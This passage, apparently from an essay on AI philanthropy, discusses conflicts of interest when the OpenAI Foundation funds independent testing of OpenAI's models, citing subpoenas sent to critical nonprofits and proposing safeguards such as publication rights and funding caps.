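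None of these cases involves a donor suppressing a finding, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a nonprofit that quietly avoids a subject to protect its next grant leaves no record of it. Donors' influence over the choice of subject is easier to see and probably more important. Fewer people will work on whether to use AI if most of the available money is for using it.

In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including Encode, whose staff helped write Not For Private Gain's report. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was funding them. Whatever the reason, a small charity hoping for a grant from the OpenAI Foundation could easily conclude that it is safer not to criticise the company.

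The conflict is strongest in the Foundation's AI resilience programme, which plans to support independent testing of AI models and research on how they affect children. OpenAI makes some of the most important models to test, and it faces lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT's users. The programme's head, Wojciech Zaremba, co-founded OpenAI. The Foundation would be paying for tests that could reduce its own wealth by billions of dollars if OpenAI's models did badly.

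Testers can reduce the conflict of interest without refusing all such money. They can insist on the right to publish, limit each donor to a small share of their budget, and get several years' funding in advance so that a bad result doesn't immediately threaten their jobs. Transluce went further when it assessed OpenAI, accepting no payment except for computing. The Foundation could also give the money to an outside body and let that body choose the testers. If the Foundation chooses them itself, the best evidence of good faith would be a second grant to a group that used its first to publish a report that embarrassed OpenAI.
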